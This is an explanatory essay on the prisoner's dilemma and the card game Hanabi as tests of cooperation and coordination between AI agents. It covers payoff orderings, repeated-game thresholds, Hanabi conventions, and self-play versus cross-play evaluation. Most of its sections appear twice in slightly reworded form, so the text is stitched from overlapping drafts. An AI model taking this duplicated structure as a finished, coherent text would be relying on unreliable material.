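# The prisoner's dilemma and Hanabi as tests of cooperation between AI agents: what they measure and what they miss

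## The two games and why researchers chose them

Researchers use two games, the prisoner's dilemma and Hanabi, to study whether artificial agents can work together. An agent is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, from a ten-line script to a large language model. The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Each of two players chooses whether to help the other or take advantage of them. Hanabi is a card game by the French designer Antoine Bauza in which a team of two to five players builds stacks of cards, and nobody can see their own hand.

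People use the word "cooperation" for both games, but they pose nearly opposite problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can easily tell what each move means, but they are tempted to make the selfish one. The difficulty in Hanabi is working out what a teammate meant, since no player has any reason to be selfish.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which police have arrested two accomplices in a bank robbery and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences for possessing firearms. Each prisoner is better off confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess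 than if they both stay silent.

Without the story, the game is a small table of points. Staying silent becomes "cooperate" and confessing becomes "defect". A common choice of numbers is 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

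Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters: T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S for the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Any payoffs that satisfy T > R > P > S make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

That ordering alone makes defection the better move. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting scores higher in both cases, so you don't have to guess what the other player will do or know what they want. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player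 can gain by changing only their own.

Researchers usually add a further condition, 2R > T + S, which matters when the players meet more than once. It ensures that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. With the numbers above, taking turns earns each player 5 points over two rounds, while steady cooperation earns 6. If the temptation payoff were 7, taking turns would earn 7, and a pair that defected half the time would outscore a pair that always cooperated. A count of cooperative moves would then be a poor measure of how well two agents work together.

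In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) distinguish two reasons to defect: greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator (T > R), and fear, the wish to avoid being exploited (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma contains both. Chicken contains only greed, because mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who expects the other to defect does better to cooperate. The Stag Hunt contains only fear, because a player who was sure the other would cooperate would cooperate too. Leibo and colleagues count all three games as social dilemmas. The term more often means a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

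### What repetition changes

In a single game, a self-interested player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is more interesting because the same two players meet many times and can respond to earlier moves, so a defection in one round may bring retaliation in a later one.

Whether the players know when the game will end matters a great deal. Suppose both know there will be exactly 100 rounds. No rounds follow round 100, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

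Most researchers avoid the problem by leaving the end open, so that after each round the game continues with some probability p. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect once, and then defects forever. If you always cooperate, you get 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). If you defect now, you get 5 points at once and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good whenever p is 1/2 or more, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. So a purely selfish player can have good reason to cooperate. But if your partner always defects, you should too, however long the game lasts.

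Repetition also changes what there is to study. An agent makes one move in a single round, but in a repeated game it follows a policy, a complete rule for choosing an action in every situation it may face. One policy is to always defect. Another is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. It defects quite often against a hostile partner, but few people would call it uncooperative for that. Leibo and colleagues argue more generally that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of single moves.

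### Hanabi

Hanabi won the Spiel des Jahres, the most prestigious prize for board games, in 2013. In 2019, Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as an AI benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*, a paper mostly from the Google laboratories DeepMind and Google Brain, and released software for playing it.

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a larger game. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they can see everyone's hand except their own.

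On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it, such as "your first and third cards are red". The hint must match at least one card. It costs one of the team's eight information tokens, and when the tokens run out nobody can give hints.
- Discard a card. This wins back one token (the team can never hold more than eight), and the player draws a replacement.
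- Play a card. If it is the next card its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If it isn't, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives. The player draws a replacement either way. A completed stack earns the team a token.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has had one last turn. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25.

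The limited supply of hint tokens makes this difficult. To identify a card for certain, its owner needs to know both its colour and its rank, and there are 25 cards to play. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. Larger teams get fewer. One hint can cover several cards, but there are still too few hints to identify every card that way, so good teams have to convey more with each hint than its literal content.

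Researchers have scored Hanabi teams that lose all their lives in two ways. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, the team gets zero. Much of the earlier research, and a 2018 Hanabi competition for computer programs, instead gave the team a point for every card it had played before it failed. A team that loses its last life after playing 18 cards scores 0 under the published rules and 18 under the lenient ones. Bard and colleagues expected the choice to matter little when an agent plays with copies of itself, since copies rarely misread each other. In their experiments, it mattered considerably when agents played with unfamiliar partners. The choice also affects how to interpret an average. Under the published rules, a team that averages 10 might score 20 in half its games and lose all its lives in the other half.

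### A hint that means more than its words

Bard and colleagues give an example of how players can learn more from a hint than it literally states. Three of the players are Anna, Ben and Carla, and it is Anna's turn. She sees that Ben holds a red 1 and a yellow 1. The red 1 is playable because nobody has started the red stack, but the yellow 1 is useless because that stack is already past 1. Carla holds a blue 1 that she could play at once if she knew about it.

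Anna could tell Ben which of his cards are 1s, but he wouldn't know which one to play. Instead she points to a single card and tells him it is red.

Taken literally, the hint tells Ben only that the card is red, so it could be any rank from 1 to 5. But Ben can ask himself why Anna used a token on it, especially when she could have told Carla about the blue 1. She would have little reason to mention a red card that he couldn't use. So it must be playable, and since the red stack is empty, it must be the red 1. Anna also named the colour when naming the rank would have been the natural way to point out a 1, which suggests that Ben has another 1 that he should not play.

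Ben has to infer all of this because it isn't in the rules. He does so by assuming that Anna knows what he can't see, wants the team to do well and expects him to think about her reasons. Psychologists call this theory of mind, which means explaining and predicting what others do by attributing beliefs and intentions to them.

Experienced players take the idea further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Anna tells Carla that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which nobody can play yet, but Carla will probably take it for the white 2, which would be playable. Ben, who plays before Carla, can see her hand and realizes she is about to make a mistake. The only sensible explanation for Anna's hint is that Ben holds the red 1 and should play it now, which would make Carla's red 2 playable. The team then plays two cards using one token. Players can also convey information by discarding.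 *A Cooperative Benchmark*, Bellemare's announcement of the project he co-authored, gives an example in which a skilled teammate deliberately discards a valuable red 2, and the player watching concludes that the other red 2 must be in their own hand.

These inferences work only if both players make them. A convention is an arbitrary but shared rule about what an action or signal means, and Hanabi allows many. Bard and colleagues found that agents produced by the same training method could end up with quite different conventions. One agent used colour hints to mean that its teammate could probably discard their fourth card, while another used them to show its teammate which card to play. Either convention can work well among players who share it, but these two agents would misread each other if they played together.

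### Cooperation and coordination

The prisoner's dilemma tests cooperation and Hanabi tests coordination, two ideas that ordinary language tends to blur. Cooperation means choosing what benefits the group even though another choice would benefit the chooser more at that moment. Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when the players want the same outcome, or when several outcomes would be acceptable. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road are coordinating, but none of them is making a sacrifice.

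The prisoner's dilemma tests cooperation using only two moves, and both players know how each one affects the score. Understanding your partner perfectly does not remove the incentive to defect, because in a single round you score more by defecting even if you know your partner will cooperate.

Hanabi tests coordination. All the players get the same score, so even a completely selfish player would want the same things from every turn as a generous one. They can still do badly if somebody misunderstands.

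Game theorists sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, such as Hanabi, they coincide. In a mixed-motive game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, they partly conflict. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Bard and colleagues call Hanabi "purely cooperative", as board gamers would, meaning that the team wins or loses together. The term is confusing because cooperation, in a stricter sense, means passing up something you could gain by letting the team down, and Hanabi never offers such a gain.

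The problems posed by the two games partly overlap. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, some friendly and some hostile, so two players face a coordination problem in reaching the same one. The Stag Hunt falls between the two games. Players can also get stuck in Hanabi, much as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. Bard and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which nobody sends deliberate signals, and no single player can improve matters by starting to, because the others would ignore them. But Hanabi players need only agree on a better set of habits to escape, and once they have, nobody is tempted to break the agreement, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

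An agent's success in one game is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how it would do in the other. An agent can excel at Hanabi without ever being tempted to defect, and cooperating faithfully in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't require interpreting ambiguous messages.

### How agents learn to play, and with whom

Many programmers have written agents' policies by hand for both games. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to raise its total reward. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained are typical. Each one estimates how much reward every available action will bring in the long run. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to see what happens. After each step, it moves its estimate for that action towards the result it got. Over millions of steps, this improves both the estimates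 and the policy.

A second learner complicates this. Each of Leibo and colleagues' agents treats the other as part of its environment, so that environment keeps changing in ways it does not account for. An alternative is opponent shaping, in which an agent learns by taking into account how its actions change what the other player learns.

Hanabi adds a difficulty of its own, because the meaning of a signal depends on all the other situations in which a player would send it. Suppose an agent tries a new kind of hint once, at random. Its partner doesn't know the new meaning and responds badly, so the agent concludes that the hint was a mistake, even though it might have worked very well if both players had adopted it together. Bard and colleagues argue that this is why standard exploration, which changes one action at a time, can lead agents to misjudge new conventions.

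The easiest practice partner to find for an agent is a copy of itself. Self-play means training or testing an agent with such copies, or with partners trained together with it. Cross-play means testing it with partners from separate training runs or of a different kind. The distinction matters a great deal in Hanabi because self-play lets a team settle on a private code that other partners don't know.

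Two especially demanding kinds of test pair an agent with partners it didn't train with. In zero-shot coordination, the agent must succeed at its first meeting with an independently trained partner. In ad hoc teamwork, it must play well with unknown partners of varied kinds, with little or no time to adapt. Bard and colleagues proposed a fairly easy version of ad hoc teamwork, in which the agent first sees ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves.

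### Why the prisoner's dilemma

AI researchers inherited the prisoner's dilemma rather than choosing it as the ideal test for AI. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, because they doubted that a Nash equilibrium was always the natural solution to a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an earlier version of the problem to David Hume, who in the eighteenth century described two farmers who lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a day's help. By 2025 a Google Scholar search for the game's name returned 62,000 results. Scholars have applied it to arms spending by rival states, price-setting by competing firms and the foundations of morality. An AI researcher who uses the game can compare results with that work.

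The prisoner's dilemma is also simple enough to describe completely with four payoffs. A policy that looks only at the previous round needs an opening move and a response to each of four outcomes (both players cooperated, both defected, or only one or the other cooperated). That makes 32 possible policies without randomness, few enough to list on a page. A computer can play millions of rounds quickly, and a researcher can often see exactly why an agent did what it did.

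The gap between individual and joint gain is easy to see in the prisoner's dilemma, where players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) described the repeated game as partly competitive and partly cooperative. He held a tournament to find out how to play it well, recruiting entrants mainly from experts in game theory.

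Leibo and colleagues object that such a small game leaves out important features of real-world dilemmas, which unfold over time, allow degrees of cooperation, and require people to act on partial information while watching what others begin to do. To show that these features matter, they built two video-game-like worlds. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that knocks the other player out for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey together. When the researchers summarised each world as a table of four payoffs, both came out as prisoner's dilemmas. Yet they found a factor that encouraged cooperation in one world and discouraged it in the other. I think this is a serious problem for drawing broad conclusions from the four-payoff version, because both worlds reduce to the same game.

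## The two games and why researchers chose them

Researchers use the prisoner's dilemma and Hanabi to study whether artificial agents can work together. An agent here is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, whether a ten-line script or a large language model. The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Two players each choose between helping the other and taking advantage of them. Hanabi is a card game by the French designer Antoine Bauza in which a team of two to five players builds stacks of cards, and nobody can see their own hand.

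People use the word "cooperation" for both games, but the games pose nearly opposite problems. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can easily tell what each move means, but they are tempted to make the selfish one. In Hanabi, nobody has any reason to be selfish, but players struggle to work out what a teammate meant.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which police have arrested two accomplices in a bank robbery and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same deal. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences for possessing firearms. Each prisoner is better off confessing, whatever the other does. Yet if both confess, they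 end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

Without the story, the game is a small table of points. Staying silent becomes "cooperate" and confessing becomes "defect". A common choice of numbers is 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

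Game theorists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), and S for the "sucker" payoff of cooperating alone (0). Any payoffs that satisfy T > R > P > S make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

That ordering is all it takes to make defection the better move. Suppose the other player cooperates: you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Suppose the other player defects: you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection wins both times, so you don't have to guess what the other player will do, or even know what the other player wants. In the jargon, defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies,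 one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. (A policy is a player's complete rule for choosing what to do. In a single round it amounts to one move.)

Researchers usually also require that 2R > T + S, which matters when the players meet more than once. Two players could take turns exploiting each other. With the numbers above, each would get 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, compared with 6 points over two rounds of steady cooperation. If the temptation payoff were 7, each would get 7 points by taking turns, more than by always cooperating. Without the condition, then, counting cooperative moves would be a poor measure of how well two agents work together.

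In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) distinguish two reasons to defect: greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator (T > R), and fear, the wish to avoid being exploited by a defector (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma contains both. The related game of Chicken contains only greed, because mutual defection is the worst outcome for everyone and a player who expects the other to defect does better to cooperate. The Stag Hunt contains only fear, because a player who was sure of the other's cooperation would cooperate too. Leibo and colleagues count all three games as social dilemmas. In its stricter sense, the term means a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

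### What repetition changes

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player does best to defect whatever the other player does. The repeated game is far more interesting because the same two players meet many times and can respond to earlier moves, so a defection in one round may bring retaliation in a later one.

It matters a great deal whether the players know when the game will end. Suppose both know there will be exactly 100 rounds. Both defect in round 100 because no later round follows. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Real people mostly ignore it and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

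Most researchers avoid the problem by leaving the end open, so that after each round the game continues with some probability p. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect once, and then defects forever. If you always cooperate, you get 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). If you defect from now on, you get 5 points at once and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when p is 1/2 or more, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. So a purely selfish player can have good reason to cooperate. But if your partner always defects, you still score best by always defecting, however long the game goes on.

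Repetition also changes what researchers study, because a policy now has to cover every history of play the agent may face. One such policy is to always defect. Another is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, and which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. After the first round, tit for tat defects every time against a partner that always defects, but few people would call it uncooperative for that. Leibo and colleagues argue more generally that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of single moves.

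### Hanabi

Hanabi won the Spiel des Jahres, the most prestigious prize for board games, in 2013, and within two years researchers were publishing work on programs that played it. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed making it a standard test. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google Brain, two of Google's AI laboratories.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in a two- or three-player game and four in a larger one. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they can see every hand except their own.

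On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it, such as "your first and third cards are red". The hint must match at least one card. It costs one of the team's eight information tokens, and when the tokens run out nobody can give hints.
- Discard a card. This wins back one token (the team can never hold more than eight), and the player draws a replacement.
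- Play a card. If it is the next card its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If it isn't, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. The player draws a replacement either way. A completed stack earns the team a token.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has had one last turn. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25.

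The limited supply of tokens makes this difficult. Players need both the colour and the rank of a card to know it for certain, and there are 25 cards to play. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. Larger teams get fewer. One hint can cover several cards, but there are still too few hints to identify every card by colour and rank, so good teams have to convey more with each hint than its literal content.

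Researchers have scored Hanabi teams that lose all their lives in two ways. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, the team gets zero. Much of the earlier research, and a 2018 competition for Hanabi programs, instead gave the team a point for every card it had played before it failed. A team that loses its last life with 18 cards on the table therefore scores 0 under the published rules and 18 under the lenient ones. Bard and colleagues thought the choice might matter little when an agent plays with copies of itself, since copies don't misread each other. In their experiments, it mattered considerably when agents played with unfamiliar partners. The choice also affects how to interpret an average, because under the published rules an average of 10 might come from a team that scores 20 in half its games and loses all its lives in the other half.

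### A hint that means more than its words

Bard and colleagues give an example of how players get extra meaning out of a hint. Three of the players are Anna, Ben and Carla. It is Anna's turn, and she can see that Ben holds a red 1 and a yellow 1. The red 1 is playable because nobody has started the red stack, but the yellow 1 is useless because a yellow 1 has already been played. Carla holds a blue 1 that she could play if she knew about it.

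Anna could tell Ben which of his cards are 1s, but he wouldn't know which of them to play. Instead she points to a single card and tells him it is red.

Taken literally, this gives Ben only the card's colour, and its rank could be anything from 1 to 5. But Ben can consider why Anna used a token on it, especially when she could have told Carla about the blue 1. She would have little reason to mention a red card that he couldn't use, so it must be playable. Since the red stack is empty, it must be the red 1. Naming the rank would have been the natural way to point out a 1, so Anna's choice to name the colour suggests that Ben has another 1 that he should not play.

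Ben has to infer all of this because it isn't in the rules. He does so by assuming that Anna knows what he can't see, wants the team to do well and expects him to think about her reasons. Psychologists call this theory of mind, which means explaining and predicting what others do by attributing beliefs and intentions to them.

Experienced players take the idea further with a move they call the finesse. Suppose Anna tells Carla that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which nobody can play yet, but Carla will probably take it for the white 2, which would be playable. Ben, who plays before Carla, can see her hand and the mistake she is about to make. The only sensible explanation for Anna's hint is that Ben holds the red 1 and should play it now, which makes Carla's red 2 playable. The team plays two cards using one token. Players can also signal by discarding. In *A Cooperative Benchmark*,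 the blog post in which he announced the project with his co-authors, Bellemare gives the example of a skilled player who deliberately discards a valuable red 2, leading the teammate watching to conclude that the other red 2 must be in their own hand.

These inferences work only if the players share them. A convention is an arbitrary but shared rule about what an action or signal means, and Hanabi allows many. Bard and colleagues found that the same training method could produce agents with quite different conventions. One agent used colour hints to mean that the teammate could probably discard their fourth card, while another used them to show which card to play. Either convention can work among players who share it, but a team that mixes the two will probably play badly.

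### Cooperation and coordination

The prisoner's dilemma and Hanabi correspond to cooperation and coordination, which ordinary language tends to blur. Cooperation means choosing what benefits the group even though another choice would be better for the chooser at that moment. Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when the players want the same outcome or would accept any of several. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road are coordinating, without any of them making a sacrifice.

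In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and both know how each choice affects the score. Understanding your partner perfectly does not remove the problem of cooperation, because in a single round you would gain by defecting even if you knew your partner would cooperate.

Hanabi is about coordination. All the players get the same score, so even a perfectly selfish player would want the same thing from every turn as a perfectly generous one. Cooperation fails when a player misunderstands another.

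Game theorists sort games by how far the players' interests agree. They coincide in a common-interest game such as Hanabi and partly conflict in a mixed-motive game such as the prisoner's dilemma, while in a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Bard and colleagues call Hanabi "purely cooperative", as board gamers would, meaning that the team wins or loses together. In a stricter sense, cooperating means passing up a chance to gain at the team's expense, and Hanabi players never have that chance.

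The separation between the two games isn't complete. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, some cooperative and some not, so the players also have to coordinate on the same one. Hanabi players, like players of the prisoner's dilemma, can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Bard and colleagues describe one in which nobody sends deliberate signals or pays attention to any. No player can improve the result by starting to signal alone, because the others would ignore the signals. But Hanabi players can escape more easily than players of the prisoner's dilemma, because they need only agree on better habits, and nobody then has a reason to break the agreement.

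So success in one game is, on its own, weak evidence of success in the other. An agent can excel at Hanabi without being tempted to defect, and can cooperate consistently in the prisoner's dilemma without having to interpret an ambiguous message.

### How agents learn to play, and with whom

For both games, many programmers have written agents' policies by hand. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to raise its total reward. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained are typical. Each one estimates how much reward every available action will bring in the long run. During training, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one. It then adjusts its estimates slightly towards the results. Over millions of steps, this improves the estimates and therefore the policy.

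Learning is more complicated when the other player is also learning. The agents of Leibo and colleagues treat each other as part of the environment, so to each agent the environment keeps changing for no apparent reason. An alternative is opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its own actions change what the other player learns.

Hanabi adds its own difficulty because the meaning of a signal depends on all the other situations in which a player would send it. Suppose an agent randomly tries a new kind of hint once. Its partner doesn't know the new meaning and responds badly, so the agent learns that the hint was a mistake, even though it might have worked very well if both players had adopted it together. Bard and colleagues argue that standard exploration, which changes one action at a time, can misjudge new signals for this reason.

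Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with partners trained together with it. Cross-play means testing it with partners from separate training runs or partners of a different kind. The difference matters especially in Hanabi because self-play lets a team settle on a code that nobody else knows.

Researchers use two demanding kinds of test to see how well agents cooperate with partners they did not train with. In zero-shot coordination, an agent must succeed with an independently trained partner the first time they meet. In ad hoc teamwork, it must play well with varied, unknown partners and has little or no time to adapt. Bard and colleagues proposed a fairly easy version of ad hoc teamwork, in which the agent first sees ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves.

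### Why the prisoner's dilemma

AI researchers largely inherited the prisoner's dilemma from other fields. In early 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether real players would reach the Nash equilibrium. The problem is older than the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to David Hume, who in the eighteenth century described two farmers who lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a day's help. By 2025, a Google Scholar search for the game's name returned 62,000 results. AI researchers who use the game can draw on all of this work, including studies of arms spending by rival states, price-setting by competing firms and the foundations of morality.

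The game is also so small that four numbers describe it completely. A policy that looks only at the previous round has to handle the opening move and four situations (both players cooperated, both defected, or one of the two ways to split), so there are only 32 such policies without randomness. Simulating a round takes almost no computation, and a researcher can often see exactly why a simple agent acted as it did.

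The prisoner's dilemma makes the gap between individual and joint gain easy to see. Two players who each make the individually better choice get 1 point apiece, when they could have had 3. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, was interested in the repeated game as a setting that is partly competitive and partly cooperative, as much of ordinary life is.

But Leibo and colleagues object that a choice between two moves leaves out much of what happens in real dilemmas, which unfold over time. People can be more or less cooperative, and they act on partial information while watching what others begin to do. To show that this matters, the researchers built two simple video games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that knocks the other player out for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey. When the researchers summarised each game as a table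 of four payoffs, both were prisoner's dilemmas. Yet they found a factor that encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other. The table misses whatever makes the two games respond differently, which limits how much anyone can conclude from it.

### Why Hanabi

Bard and colleagues explained in 2019 why they chose Hanabi. Their reasons are best read as claims for later experiments to test.

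Bard and colleagues' main claim is that Hanabi gives theory of mind a prominent role. They observe that beginners hint at playable cards in their very first game, and that their teammates confidently play cards they have only partly identified. They also note that experienced players' guides explain conventions in terms of what teammates believe and intend. These observations suggest that people use theory of mind when they play, though Bard and colleagues admit that this is hard to quantify. A program may not need to play that way. Some hand-written programs treat each hint as a code number that carries information for every teammate at once, and each teammate works out their own share by looking at the other hands. When five copies of the same program play together, the best of these programs comes close to a perfect score without reasoning about why a teammate gave a hint. A high score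 in self-play is therefore not enough to show theory of mind. The claim is more plausible for play with strangers, where no code is available in advance.

Researchers also chose Hanabi because it has no separate channel for "cheap talk", the game theorist's term for messages a player can send without giving anything up. Many earlier experiments on communication between agents had provided such a channel. In Hanabi, a hint uses up a token and a turn, and players can otherwise signal only through moves that affect the game. Bard and colleagues compare this to the bidding in bridge. People playing in person can also watch each other's eyes or notice a long hesitation, but agents playing through the software can't.

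Hanabi also takes little computing power to simulate. The software that Bard and colleagues released takes about 0.1 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor, so simulating the 100 million turns allowed in their more modest training challenge would take under three hours. Their agent needed about seven days on a powerful graphics chip to learn from that many turns. Their larger experiment used 20 billion turns, which Bellemare puts at roughly 166 million hours of play for a casual human. Bard and colleagues note that human beginners pick up the basic idea in one game.

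Finally, researchers wanted a game unlike those that computers had already mastered. In chess and Go, players can see the whole state of the game. Poker has hidden information, but like chess and Go it sets players against each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy limits how badly an agent can do, whoever its opponent is. Hanabi offers no such guarantee, because a policy that works very well with one set of teammates can fail with another. A Hanabi agent's score therefore means little without knowing who its teammates were.

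Bard and colleagues' hopes for Hanabi involve two kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures, which for Hanabi means that a good score reflects reasoning about beliefs and intentions. The researchers also expected techniques for such reasoning to help in "broader collaborative efforts, especially those with human partners". To indicate how an agent would do in those efforts, a Hanabi score would need predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts behaviour in other tasks. The researchers' experiments could not settle either question. No humans took part, because they judged human performance too difficult to measure properly, and they used hand-written programs for comparison instead.

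## What game theory says a score can show

The share of rounds in which an agent cooperates and the number of cards a Hanabi team plays are easy to count but harder to interpret as evidence about the agent. Game theory helps by identifying the policies a self-interested player could sensibly follow. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many such policies, with very different rates of cooperation.

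### When cooperation pays

A selfish player has reason to cooperate with a partner who answers any defection by defecting forever, provided the chance p of another round is high enough. How high depends on the payoffs. Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − p) in total. Defecting brings T now and P in every later round, which comes to T + pP/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

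The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from defecting, and the bottom is that gain plus the loss in each later round. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a threshold of 2/4, or 0.5. Changing the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 would lower the threshold to 0.25, while changing the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2 would raise it to about 0.67. So a selfish agent might have reason to cooperate in one prisoner's dilemma experiment but not in another with equally long games.

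Game theorists call permanent retaliation the grim trigger. No punishment is harsher, because a player can always secure at least P by defecting. Below the threshold, no threat can keep two selfish players cooperating in every round, but they may still cooperate in some rounds. With the usual payoffs, they can take turns exploiting each other, each threatening to defect forever if the other doesn't cooperate when it's their turn. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now but expects 5 in the next round, and does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting whenever p is at least 0.25. At p = 0.4, a pair that cooperates half the time may therefore be using a quite sophisticated strategy like this one.

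A milder punishment deters defection only if the game is likely to last longer. For example, a player can exploit tit for tat by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With the usual payoffs, this earns more than steady cooperation until p reaches 2/3.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, applied a stricter test to the 16 deterministic policies that depend only on the previous round, leaving aside the opening move. To pass, a policy must be a best reply to itself after every possible round, including rounds that would never occur if both players followed it. Always defecting passes however long the game is likely to last. The grim trigger passes above the threshold just derived. Win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move last time,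 passes only if the game is likely to last long enough and T + P < 2R. The usual payoffs don't meet the second condition, because both sides equal 6.

Cooperation between two tit-for-tat players is stable only as long as neither defects. After a single defection, they take turns retaliating forever and average 2.5 points a round, so either would do better to forgive.

### Many equilibria, many cooperation rates

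The folk theorem for repeated games covers any pair of average payoffs that two players could produce by some pattern of play, provided each player gets more than the punishment payoff P. If p is close enough to 1, a Nash equilibrium yields those averages. The players follow the pattern, and each threatens to defect forever if the other departs from it. Neither wants to trigger the threat, because the pattern gives both of them more than permanent defection does.

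Many of these equilibria look strange. Two players could cooperate in one round out of ten and defect in the other nine, averaging 1.2 points each. With the usual payoffs, the grim trigger can sustain this pattern once p exceeds about 0.93. In another equilibrium, one player cooperates every time while the other cooperates in only two rounds out of three. The first player averages 2 points, which is still more than under permanent defection, and the second averages 3.67. Cooperation in every round and defection in every round are also equilibria.

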